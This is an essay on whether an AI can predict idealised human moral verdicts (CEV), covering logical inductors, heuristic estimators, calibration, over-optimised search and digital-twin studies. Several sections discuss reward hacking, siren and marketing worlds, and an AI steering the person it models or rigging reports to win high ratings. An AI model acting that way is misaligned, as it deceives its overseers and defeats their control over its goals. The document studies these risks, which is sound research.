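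Ruth's condemnation of torture is like the comparison with squares, because no small change to her year of thought would reverse it. Her vote on the water may or may not be that stable. Suppose the system estimates how strongly she will lean towards rationing at the end of the year, where any lean above zero means she votes for it, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If its estimate is +8, it should assign a probability close to 100% to her voting to ration. If its estimate is +0.5, it should assign about 60%.

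A long deliberation can make even good predictions useless. Suppose the verdict depends on 20 turning points, each of which would reverse it if it went the other way. If the system predicts each one correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an even number of mistakes cancels out and an odd number gives the wrong verdict. The chance that it gets the verdict right is

½(1 + 0.8²⁰) ≈ 50.6%.

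The verdict is then almost as hard to guess as whether the number of primes is odd. But if each of the 20 points shifted Ruth's view only slightly, some of the mistakes would cancel out and the rest might not matter.

Yudkowsky's 78% to 82% is an estimate of size. He thought most of the fine detail in individual minds might not affect what humanity agrees on, so that size may be easier to estimate than Ruth's vote, except where one persuasive speaker could sway millions of people.

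### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues developed the idea of a reasoner that only has to guard against bookies with limited computing power. They call it logical induction and describe it as a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share, and a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes the statements it has proved.

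The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader specifies how many shares it would buy or sell, depending on the prices, and it must compute this in polynomial time, the usual standard for a fast program. Suppose "Ruth would vote to ration" costs 20 cents and "Ruth would vote for free pumping" costs 30 cents, and the prover has shown that exactly one of them is true. A trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents, and the pair is certain to be worth $1. This trade requires no information about Ruth. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat it every day and make an unlimited profit.

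A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that a computer program can produce one. Each day, their program adds one more trader from a list of all polynomial-time traders. It gives each trader a budget, gives less weight to those later on the list, and merges them into a single large trader. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

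The prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices, so the search is circular in the same way as predicting Carl, who votes against whatever he is told he will do. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, a statement such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" might have no stable price, because traders could rush to buy it at 49 cents and to sell it at 50.

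*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises what follows from this criterion. Every price eventually settles, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0, and the settled prices together obey the laws of probability.

A much simpler program could eventually get the theorems right by listing every proof, but a logical inductor can also price them accurately before their proofs are found. Suppose a fast program can write out an endless list of true statements, each of which takes far longer to prove than to write down. For statements far enough down the list, the price of the nth statement will be close to $1 by day n, even if its proof won't be found for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough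 of them. If idealised deliberation always condemned plans of some easily recognised kind, the prices would eventually reflect this without anyone running each deliberation.

When a series of statements has no pattern that a fast program can use, their prices settle at the frequency with which such statements are true, so a claim that some very late digit of pi is a 7 ends up at about 10 cents. Ruth votes to ration in two of the six orders in which she could hear *Births*, *Well* and *Farms*. Suppose that, over an endless series of votes like hers, the definition takes the order from digits that no fast program can predict, and each order comes up equally often. The price of "she would vote to ration" would then settle at about 33 cents.

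### A price on the day of the vote

The board has to vote on a particular date, but none of these guarantees covers the prices on that date. They apply only in the limit, or far enough along an endless list, and include no bound on how far that is.

Garrabrant and his co-authors also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to get close to $1 and stay there. If a program could do this for every degree of closeness, it could determine whether any given statement has a proof, which no program can do. A bound on this time could still exist for one particular verdict, but they don't provide one.

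A logical inductor also remains one if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. The market could price "Ruth would vote to ration" at 99 cents every day until the board meets, for no reason, and still satisfy the criterion, though a sensible designer wouldn't build such a market.

Computing the prices would also take far too long. Garrabrant and his co-authors describe the running time as "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are a theoretical ideal that might inspire faster methods and aren't intended for practical use. Their program also can't prioritise an important question. It prices statements about Ruth alongside every other mathematical statement it considers, even if the board needs an answer soon.

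The market also depends on shares paying out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only for proven statements would estimate whether a statement has a proof, rather than whether it is true. Garrabrant's team avoids this by valuing a trader's shares in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far, so even statements that nobody can prove or disprove can have sensible probabilities.

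Ruth's verdict is different. Running the deliberation would prove it, but nobody will live to see the result. Real traders could still make money from inconsistent prices, as they did when the two votes cost 50 cents together. But prices of 20 and 80 cents are as consistent as 80 and 20, so to choose between them, the traders need evidence from related questions that somebody has answered.

### The best guess a fast program can make

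Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet that someone can settle. You are walking with a friend when a car passes with the number plate 7614829. Your friend, who is only guessing, bets that the number isn't prime and offers you odds of 10 to 1. You can't test it in your head, but you know that about 6% of numbers of that size are prime. You also see that it is odd and that neither 3 nor 5 divides it, which raises the probability to

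0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 22%.

At those odds you need only about a 9% chance of winning to break even, so you take the bet. You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099, but 22% was a reasonable estimate for someone who couldn't do the full calculation.

Kosoy turns this into a definition. Questions come from some probability distribution, each has a right answer of 0 or 1, and a program P has to estimate the answer in polynomial time. P is optimal if no other polynomial-time program Q does noticeably better on average:

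E[(P − answer)²] ≤ E[(Q − answer)²] + ε.

Here ε is an allowance that becomes negligible as the questions get larger. Because the error is squared, a program that estimates a probability of 22% gets its best expected score by reporting 22%.

These estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under certain conditions, for example, about 30% of the statements to which P gives a probability near 30% turn out to be true. But the estimates can also be useless for some sets of questions. If some functions are quick to compute but infeasible to reverse, as most cryptographers believe, then there are sets of questions on which no fast program can do better than answering ½ every time. Whether the number of primes below a given large number is odd may be a question of this kind.

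Kosoy's approach seems better suited to verdicts than a market in all of mathematics, because it requires only a set of questions with definite answers, which a deliberation that is certain to finish provides. However, it doesn't provide a way to find the best program. Kosoy proves that every such problem has an optimal estimator if the program may receive a short string of advice, but the advice may be the best program itself, which someone would already have to know.

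Another of Kosoy's theorems does give a method. It requires a fast way to generate sample questions with estimates of their answers. Individual estimates can be poor as long as they are right on average. The method runs every program up to a certain length on the samples for a limited time and keeps the one with the smallest error. There are about 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, too many to try in practice, but machine learning does something similar with a more efficient search. The system would need samples that nobody has: moral questions with estimates of what people would conclude after a thousand years, whose errors cancel out on average.

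### Estimating without running

The Alignment Research Center has looked for ways to estimate what a computation will do from its structure, without running it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano and colleagues asked whether there was a general way to do this using arguments that fall short of proof. Their basic idea is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, so that the average of their product is the product of their averages:

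E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

The estimate for the number plate treats "3 doesn't divide it" and "5 doesn't divide it" as separate pieces of evidence and multiplies their effects.

A good estimator should also respect proofs, and its estimate shouldn't change when arguments are repeated or reordered. Ruth doesn't always meet this standard, since her vote could depend on the order in which she hears three arguments. An estimator would still need to consider all the arguments about how she will deliberate and give her vote the same probability whatever order it considers them in. Christiano and his colleagues listed six properties of this kind and knew of no estimator that had all of them.

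*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes another requirement, that an estimator's best guess of its later estimate should equal its present estimate. If the system gives a 60% probability that Ruth would ration, but predicts that its average estimate after studying *Well* would be 70%, it should give 70% now. The requirement is attractive here because designers could check it without knowing any verdict. But a system that always gave 50% for Ruth's votes, regardless of the information it received, would pass.

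In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete aim, which it explains in *Competing with sampling*. The easiest way to estimate a neural network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. The organisation conjectures that a method based on the network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes this "matching sampling principle". It also reports that methods using the network's internal structure can estimate the probability of very rare outputs better than naive sampling.

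*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports the conjecture in one setting. It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple neural networks made of layers, with random weights rather than trained ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method passes an approximate description of all possible inputs through the layers, without running the network on any of them. For networks with wide layers, this was substantially more efficient than sampling.

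A network with random weights is a favourable case, like counting primes, because many small random effects average out in a wide layer. A trained network, like Ruth, has particular tendencies that need not average out. *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer networks. But the Alignment Research Center says that matching sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained models, would be "a major research breakthrough". Ruth's brain has about 10¹⁵ connections, which is two trillion times the number of parameters in that model.

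Even a proof of the conjecture might not help with the longest deliberations. The conjecture concerns matching the accuracy of sampling for the same amount of computation. If a system can't complete even one run, sampling provides no information, so a method could match it and still be uninformative. The conjecture would be more useful if the system could complete a few runs but needed the accuracy of millions, or needed to determine whether some rare sequence of events would lead people to approve of torture. The organisation is developing these methods for another purpose. *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director, describes the aim as explaining the behaviour of neural networks in order to detect and correct misalignment.

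### What counts as a good approximation

In an online exchange with Christiano, Kosoy objected to using AI to predict the results of very long deliberation. Exact predictions might be infeasible, and it is hard to define a valid approximation without first specifying the AI's goal in some other way. Kosoy still thought the approach was worth exploring.

Kosoy's own estimators show why this is hard. Suppose the system has to answer 1,000 moral questions, ten of which are about water. One program gets the other 990 exactly right and is completely confident in the wrong answer on all ten water questions. Another gives the right answer a probability of 90% on every question. The average squared errors are

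first program: 10 × 1² / 1,000 = 0.01

second program: 1,000 × 0.1² / 1,000 = 0.01

The programs are equally good by this measure, but the first is disastrous for Ruth's board. The designers could give the water questions more weight, but they would have to know how much each question matters to choose the weights, and that is one of the things they wanted to learn from the deliberation.

Christiano replied that nobody needs to define an approximate verdict, because the system can choose its actions while uncertain about the exact utility, U. If water matters a great deal, U will reflect this, so a system with sensible beliefs about U will be more careful with the water.

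This answers the objection about weights, but it also makes everything depend on whether the system's beliefs about U are sensible. So far nobody has a standard that would settle what those beliefs should be for one verdict on one date. Suppose two systems have the same definition of U, the same records and internally consistent beliefs, but one gives a 30% probability that Ruth would ration and the other gives 70%. They could recommend opposite policies to the board, and nobody can run the deliberation to see which probability was closer.

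### Checking the 99%

People usually judge a forecaster by her record. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, she is well calibrated. To check Yudkowsky's 99% this way, the designers would need to collect many claims that the system made with 99% confidence and find out how many were true. They can't do that if nobody ever computes the verdicts.

Logical inductors also depend on feedback. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's errors on a series of statements average out to zero if a fast program can work out whether the earlier statements were true before the inductor assigns a probability to the next. Without feedback, the guarantee is much weaker. If the proportion of true statements keeps swinging up and down, the inductor's probabilities may look badly wrong most of the time.

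A reasoner can be right to give every statement in a series a probability of 50% and still have a record that looks terrible. For example, the statements may come in clusters, each larger than the last, where all the statements in a cluster are true if some distant digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digit should give each statement 50%, but if the digit is even, it may see a billion of these statements in a row turn out true.

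Moral verdicts could cluster in the same way. A thousand of them might depend on whether an act can be wrong if it makes no particular person worse off, the issue behind Ruth's vote. If the system gave all thousand a 99% probability and all turned out to be true, that would be closer to passing one test than a thousand. A good record can also mislead because a forecaster can cheat. If only half of its 80% claims are coming true, it can raise that share by also assigning 80% to statements it knows are true.

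The designers could test the system on deliberations short enough to carry out. They could ask volunteers to study moral questions for a week, a month or a year, have the system predict what each of them will conclude, and compare the predictions with the actual conclusions. This could expose a bad system. If only 80% of the predictions it made with 99% confidence about one-year deliberations came true, the designers would have little reason to trust the same level of confidence about a thousand years of deliberation.

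Passing is less informative, because the short deliberations may go differently from the long one. In the third month, Ruth heard the argument about who will be born, and it took her until the end of the year to decide what was wrong with it. If many people were impressed by that argument at first and rejected it later, a test that ended after three months would favour a system that predicted free pumping, which is the wrong answer for the full year. More volunteers wouldn't correct this, because they would all stop too early.

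A pattern can hold in every case anyone has checked and still fail. The logarithmic integral, for example, is a formula that estimates the number of primes below x. For every reasonably large x at which anyone has counted the primes, its estimate is slightly too high. But in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often. The earliest switch anyone has located is near 10³¹⁶. We have no comparable theorem about Ruth.

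The designers could look at how quickly people stop changing their minds. Suppose they follow 1,000 questions and find that 100 conclusions reverse in the first year and 50 in the second. If the number keeps halving, 25 will reverse in the third year and only about 25 more in total after that. If it falls as 100/n in year n, 33 will reverse in the third year and about 565 more after that by year 1,000. Chance could explain the difference between 25 and 33 reversals in the third year. By the fifth year, the difference would be between 6 and 20, and the designers could probably tell which pattern they were seeing.

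So patience helps, and a steep fall in reversals would be a good reason to trust predictions about the next few decades. In a third possible pattern, reversals nearly stop and then begin again after a century or two, once people have outlived everyone they grew up with and no longer expect to die. A steep fall wouldn't rule this out, because no volunteer has deliberated under those conditions.

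## What a model's report of human judgement is worth as evidence

A system that pursues CEV can't look up verdicts, but it can easily produce reports. It might train a model on Ruth's letters and past votes, ask how she would vote on the water after a year of thought, and get the answer "ration". The system can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to trust this answer:

odds after the report = odds before × Pr("ration" | she would ration) / Pr("ration" | she would allow free pumping).

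If the model prints "ration" 90% of the time when that is the verdict and 10% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 9. A system that started at even odds should move to 9 to 1, or 90%, when the model prints "ration". A model that prints "ration" for everyone has a ratio of 1, so its reports shouldn't change the odds. It would still be right about nine in ten board members if that many would end up voting to ration.

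A system that took the report for the verdict would skip this calculation and trust both models equally.

### Where the errors come from

Any model the system can run is likely to be simpler than Ruth. A model that left out her unease, for example, might print "pump freely" no matter how many times the system ran it. If there is a 20% chance that a design flaw makes the model get the water question wrong every time, then even after a thousand runs give the same answer, there is still at least a 20% chance that the answer is wrong.

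The model may also stop too early. If it simulates Ruth's year accurately but runs out of computing time in June, it may print "pump freely", which may be what she would have said in June. The system can check whether her view is still shifting then but, as with the volunteers' conclusions, a settled view may still change later.

Other errors arise because the question is unlike anything in the training data. Ruth doesn't discuss in her letters whether an act can wrong someone who wouldn't exist without it, so a model trained on them has to guess, like the diary model asked about a missing childhood memory. A reader can't tell from the style of the answer whether it comes from something Ruth believes or from what people who write like her tend to say.

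Finally, the AI may influence the report by choosing the wording of the question, what the modelled Ruth reads and the order in which she hears the arguments. Since her vote can depend on that order, an AI that already favoured one policy could pick an order that led her to vote for it. The report would then reflect the AI's preference, whatever Ruth would have concluded under fairer conditions.

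*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) explains why learning values is more vulnerable to this than learning facts. The values an agent already has affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. Armstrong argues that the problem can be fully solved for agents that work with probability distributions over utility functions, though he accepts that this design may be too restrictive.

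### A model that is right 90% of the time

The system also has to choose between plans. Imagine that idealised deliberation would find 1% of the possible plans for the valley acceptable, and that the model judges each plan correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 plans, 10 are acceptable, and the model approves 9 of them. It also wrongly approves 99 of the other 990. The probability that an approved plan is acceptable is therefore

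9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8.3%.

The model's approval is useful evidence, since it raises the probability that a plan is acceptable from 1% to about 8%. But a system that relied on approval alone would choose an unacceptable plan eleven times out of twelve. The model's rejections are much more reliable, because only one of the 892 plans it rejects is acceptable.

The model would have to be right about 99.9% of the time for an approved plan to have a 90% chance of being acceptable. The designers could instead require three models to agree. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve an average of 7.29 acceptable plans and 0.99 unacceptable ones, so an approved plan has an 88% chance of being acceptable. But models trained on the same letters are likely to share mistakes. If they shared all their mistakes, the chance would be 8%, the same as with one model.

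The result depends as much on the share of plans that are acceptable (1%) as on the model's accuracy (90%). If Ruth's neighbours proposed the plans, 90% of the plans might be acceptable, since neighbours rarely suggest anything terrible. An approved plan would then be acceptable with a probability of almost 99%, with no change in the model's accuracy. Designers who tested the model only on neighbours' proposals could conclude that its approval was nearly always right. They would be badly wrong once the system generated millions of plans that no neighbour would think of.

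### Searching for the highest rating

So far the system has taken any plan the model approves. If it instead rates all the plans and takes the highest-rated one, it favours plans whose ratings are too high.

Some of this is harmless. If the true value of plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the model's rating adds an independent error of the same size, the best-rated of 1,000 plans will have a rating about 4.6 points above average but a true value only about 2.3 points above average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this shortfall the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The system should expect the plan to be worth less than its rating, but it still does much better than it would by choosing at random.

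An error that is the same for every plan does even less damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true value plus a constant. The constant doesn't change the ranking, so picking the highest score still picks the best plan. Searching becomes dangerous when the largest errors belong to plans that are actually bad.

Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* is about plans of this kind. He imagines an evil AI that can only choose which future worlds to show us. It designs a siren world, which is irresistible on inspection but hides enormous suffering. The world looks strange at first, but the longer the inspector studies it, the more it seems to reveal about what they have always valued, and every doubt they have becomes another reason to approve. Armstrong then points out that siren worlds are possible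 even if no one designs them, so a search through all possible worlds will eventually find one.

Armstrong also describes marketing worlds, which are the worlds best at winning the inspector's approval. They need not hide anything evil, but a really good world is unlikely to be one of them, because its inhabitants don't organise their lives around convincing a hypothetical observer that they are happy. He thinks adding more checks doesn't solve this, because the search then finds the worlds best at passing all the checks.

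Suppose one plan in a million is a bad plan that the model rates above every other plan, and the model rates all the others perfectly. The more plans the search covers, the more likely it is to include a bad one that the model ranks first.

| Plans searched | Value of the best ordinary plan, in standard deviations above average | Chance that the search includes a siren |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.001% |
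| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 9.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 5.3 | 99.995% |

Expanding the search from 1,000 plans to 10 million improves the best ordinary plan by about two standard deviations and makes it almost certain that the system will choose a siren. If a siren is 1,000 standard deviations worse than an average plan, the system does best to stop after a few hundred plans. But to calculate that stopping point, it needs to know how common and how bad sirens are, and the model that rates them highly can't provide either number.

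A thousand random worlds probably wouldn't include a siren, but Armstrong thinks one would need to search at least a trillion to find a good world. He suggests choosing at random among worlds that seem acceptable, or considering only the results of 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, which would leave about 33 million worlds. Random choice works only if most of the worlds that seem acceptable really are. If 1% of plans are acceptable and the model is right 90% of the time, 92% of the plans it approves are unacceptable.

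A commenter on the essay pointed out a problem with restricting the search to realistic decisions. Some of these decisions might lead to a slightly faulty AI, and worlds run by such an AI might commonly look better than they are. Another comment describes an inspector who checks a predicted future by looking at a random spot on the Earth's surface and finds a billboard. A paperclip-making AI in that future put up the billboard, which gives a persuasive argument for building such an AI and instructions for doing so. The inspector follows the instructions, so it no longer matters which decision they were judging.

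One objection in the discussion was that the things people value tend to go together. If you ask for a fast and efficient car, you also get an aerodynamic one. Similarly, a world with excellent education, freedom and wealth would probably have little crime, and it might take extra work to produce one with a lot of crime. Armstrong answered that this stops being true at the extremes. There are worlds with plenty of both bananas and apples, but the world with the most bananas possible probably has no apples. A marketing world is also optimised to convince its inspector. The more control an AI has over how people look and behave, the more easily it can make their world seem happy, so it would sacrifice real freedom for the appearance of freedom.

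The objection seems right about modest searches, and Armstrong seems right about extreme ones. Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, wrote that this was why he had never seen a viable alternative to CEV in asking what a person would think of a world seen through a fixed window. CEV depends on what people would want, which needn't involve showing them any worlds. But a system that compares plans by asking a model of Ruth to rate them is again relying on a person's view through a fixed window.

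### Measurements of over-optimised scores

AI developers already face a smaller version of this problem. To train a language model, they often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score is a report on people's preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly.

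Leo Gao and colleagues measured the result in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score at first rose roughly with √K, where K measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. Beyond a certain K, the gold score fell while training continued to raise the score it was optimising.

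Later experiments have found the same pattern with other scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a checklist-based score. The training score and the gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the gold score had fallen below that peak, while the training score had climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Armstrong could cite the divergence after step 240 against his critic's view that good things go together, although the critic could cite the earlier steps in support of it.

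The scores can also reward the appearance of careful judgement. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal-reasoning model to earn a higher score reduced its accuracy on 320 new examples by 43 percentage points. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. A model of Ruth trained to produce convincing moral reasoning could go wrong in the same way, and nobody would have an answer key for detecting the errors.

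The decline isn't inevitable. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, true quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start as optimisation gets stronger. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies systems that generate N answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Roughly, a larger N keeps helping if correct answers dominate among the very highest scores, even if extreme scores are fairly common.

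Researchers have also tried to prevent the decline. One method, similar to Armstrong's suggestion of choosing less greedily, usually picks high-scoring options but sometimes picks others. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robots choosing among 75 possible actions, with ten repetitions of each of 60 cases. The method helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports better results from lowering the scores of answers unlike those the reward model usually receives. With this penalty, performance kept improving as N grew.

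A penalty for unfamiliarity would probably have excluded the billboard. It might also exclude the conclusions CEV is supposed to discover, since a year of thought could lead Ruth to views unlike anything in the records. The experimenters could tell whether a penalty was too strong or too weak because they had a separate measure of true quality. *Tail Competition* notes that a method called HedgeTune also uses validation data to decide how hard to optimise. No such data exists for idealised verdicts.

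Aouad and colleagues calculate how much data a search needs. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has an independent true value drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A system learns about these values only from M comparisons, each showing which of two answers people prefer, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. However the system uses the comparisons, the average improvement over an uninformed choice is at most

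σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms limits the improvement, so moving further from the original answers (increasing K) stops helping once the data term is the smaller one. Extra data also helps very slowly. Even if every answer is relevant (p = 1), increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The same square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons generated by a large reward model.

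Choosing the best of N answers gives a K of at most ln N. The formula therefore suggests, very roughly, that a system shouldn't search through many more plans than it has comparisons. For comparisons between idealised verdicts, M is zero, so the limit is also zero and the system could do no better than an uninformed choice. This is too pessimistic about CEV, because the formula assumes that the values of different answers are unrelated. We can tell that Ruth would condemn torture without having seen any of her idealised verdicts, because present preferences are evidence about them. But this evidence becomes weaker the further a plan is from anything people have considered.

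### Could the AI steer the person it is modelling?

In Christiano's 2012 proposal, the AI tries to maximise the number U that Ruth submits. One commenter on the proposal worried that it would be easier for the AI to influence Ruth than to change the valley.

Ruth has an unlimited computer and can simulate the AI, and the AI can work this out even though it never meets her and can't send her a message. If it is disposed to produce something extremely persuasive whenever a simulated Ruth might be watching, the copy on her screen will do so too. She might then type a high number or choose a goal that is trivial to achieve, and the AI would get its high U without doing anything useful about the water. The commenter came to think this was a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever sort of output the hypothetical person produces.

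Another commenter replied that the AI can control people's deliberation only if they pay attention to it. Ruth should therefore start without any input from the AI and shouldn't run a copy of it, just as she shouldn't run any other dangerous program. If nothing the AI might do would change what she sees, it can't steer her. The commenter compares this to keeping an AI in a box, except that here the people are inside and have to keep the AI out.

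This answer is incomplete, because in the version with a single number Ruth must learn what the AI does before she can rate it. The reply accepts that she will let the AI in once she is powerful enough, because she controls it by judging its behaviour. But the AI should influence only the final number, by doing things that score well, and should have no control over the people who decide what to score. The first commenter doubted that this distinction would stay so clear. Ruth and her companions might find it useful to predict how the AI would respond to several possible goals before choosing one, though they might wait until they knew how to do so safely.

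If Ruth decides what she values before she looks at the AI, the copy can't alter her standard. The copy may still convince her that the valley meets that standard when it doesn't, as a siren world would. The reply also relies on Ruth keeping the AI out at the start, when she is alone and knows the least about the danger.

A real system can steer its reports more easily by helping to train the model of Ruth or by writing the descriptions of the plans she rates. Neither requires her to simulate the system. A system whose goal is a high rating has a reason to do this, but one whose goal is to satisfy the verdict has a reason not to, because it can't learn anything about the verdict from a report it has rigged.

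### Predicting considered judgements

Only one of the experiments described here gave people extra time to deliberate and then tested how well machines could predict their final judgements. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Participants gave the probability that a statement was true, then had two chances to revise their answer. For statements that involved rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, they had 15 seconds to answer, then another 60 and another 180 to reconsider. For statements by politicians and journalists, they could search the web, and the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

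Evans and colleagues scored the programs' predictions of each person's final probability by average squared error, so lower is better. A program that always predicted 50% scored 0.138 on the estimates and 0.137 on the political statements. The best method scored 0.098 on the estimates and 0.123 on the political statements. It combined different people's judgements of the same statement, ignoring the statement's content and who was answering. This method requires someone to have already answered the question, so it couldn't predict the first idealised verdict on anything.

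The team also hid 97% of the slow judgements from the programs during training, leaving mostly quick ones to learn from. On the estimates, the best error rose only to 0.112. Evans and colleagues warn that their dataset is unlikely to be a good test, so this result is weak evidence that programs can predict deliberation from few examples of it. People's slow judgements were more accurate than their quick ones, but the two were more similar than the team had hoped, so there was less deliberation to predict. The team also couldn't reliably distinguish differences between people from noise.

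One comparison shows that predicting a judgement is different from knowing the truth. A program that had all the correct answers, and predicted that everyone would be certain of them, scored 0.216 on the estimates and 0.242 on the political statements. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, because people given eight minutes are often unsure or wrong. The experiment can't show whether people given a thousand years would converge on the truth, at least on questions of fact. If they did, a program that knew the truth would predict their judgements well.

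Its questions also had correct answers, while Ruth's question about the water may have no correct answer independent of what she would conclude. The team tried a more personal task, asking researchers how useful they found machine learning papers, but volunteers didn't provide enough data. The project's web page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, lists the app that collected the judgements as discontinued.

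### Simulating particular people

More recently, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to imitate individuals. They interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each, gave the model the transcripts, and asked it to answer surveys as each person would. Since people don't always repeat their own answers, the team divided the model's accuracy by how consistently each person gave the same answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means that the model matched the person's answers as well as the person did. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives scores of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, when the model had only the interview, and 0.86 when it also had survey answers. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74. The person-specific models scored 0.80 on a personality test and 0.66 on economic games.

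A second team created Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people, each based on answers to over 500 questions. The twins were 72% accurate on questions the model hadn't seen. That was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which implies that people matched them only about 82% of the time. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that neither this study nor Park's used much beyond well-known surveys and experiments, which the language models may have seen in training. They add that the Twin-2K-500 researchers didn't compare their twins with a model that had only demographic information.

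Peng and colleagues therefore invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, and asked their twins the same questions. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

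| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The question and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The question and over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were about 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random answers and 73% for a model given no information about the person. Nearly all of a twin's accuracy therefore reflects how people in general answer. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the 14 demographic facts improved accuracy very little, and the difference was not statistically significant. It did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.2.

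With a correlation of 0.2, a twin's answer is weak evidence about Ruth. If the answers follow bell curves, someone whose twin favours rationing more than the average twin does has about a 56% chance of favouring it more than the average person. This makes the ratio in Bayes' rule about 1.3, compared with 9 for the hypothetical model that was right 90% of the time.

In these studies, the twins' errors about individuals often didn't cancel out. If they had, they might matter less for CEV, which is mainly concerned with what large numbers of people would agree on. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that this error is about as large as the error from asking only ten people, so on questions people can answer now, a poll that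 small would do as well as the average of all the twins.

The twins were also "hyper-rational", in the study's terms. This may not make them better models of idealised people, because the people they are supposed to imitate had no say in how the twins became more rational. A twin of Ruth that ignored her unease because she had no argument for it might seem more rational than she is, but it would miss the reason she votes to ration.

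The results apply to one way of building twins, and better models or richer information may improve them. Park's interviews might capture more about a person than survey answers do. It's hard to tell, because his team's data aren't public and, as Peng and colleagues note, outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. The two teams also measured correlation differently. Park's team compared answers across questions for each person, which tends to give higher figures because a twin can raise its score by giving popular answers.

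Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a language model they described in *Nature* in 2025, on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, and it still predicted well after some changes to the experiments. This suggests that a model can learn general patterns in how people choose, which would help on questions where people resemble one another. But the participants made these choices in experimental sessions, without spending months reconsidering what they valued.

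*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tests personas built from real people's survey histories. It summarises earlier evidence that simulated respondents can get averages roughly right while distorting how much people differ and how their answers relate to each other. Language models may also change their answers when someone reorders or relabels the options. If a model of Ruth switches from "ration" to "pump freely" because free pumping has moved from option B to option A, its answer reflects the order of the options rather than Ruth's judgement.

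### Scoring a verdict nobody has reached

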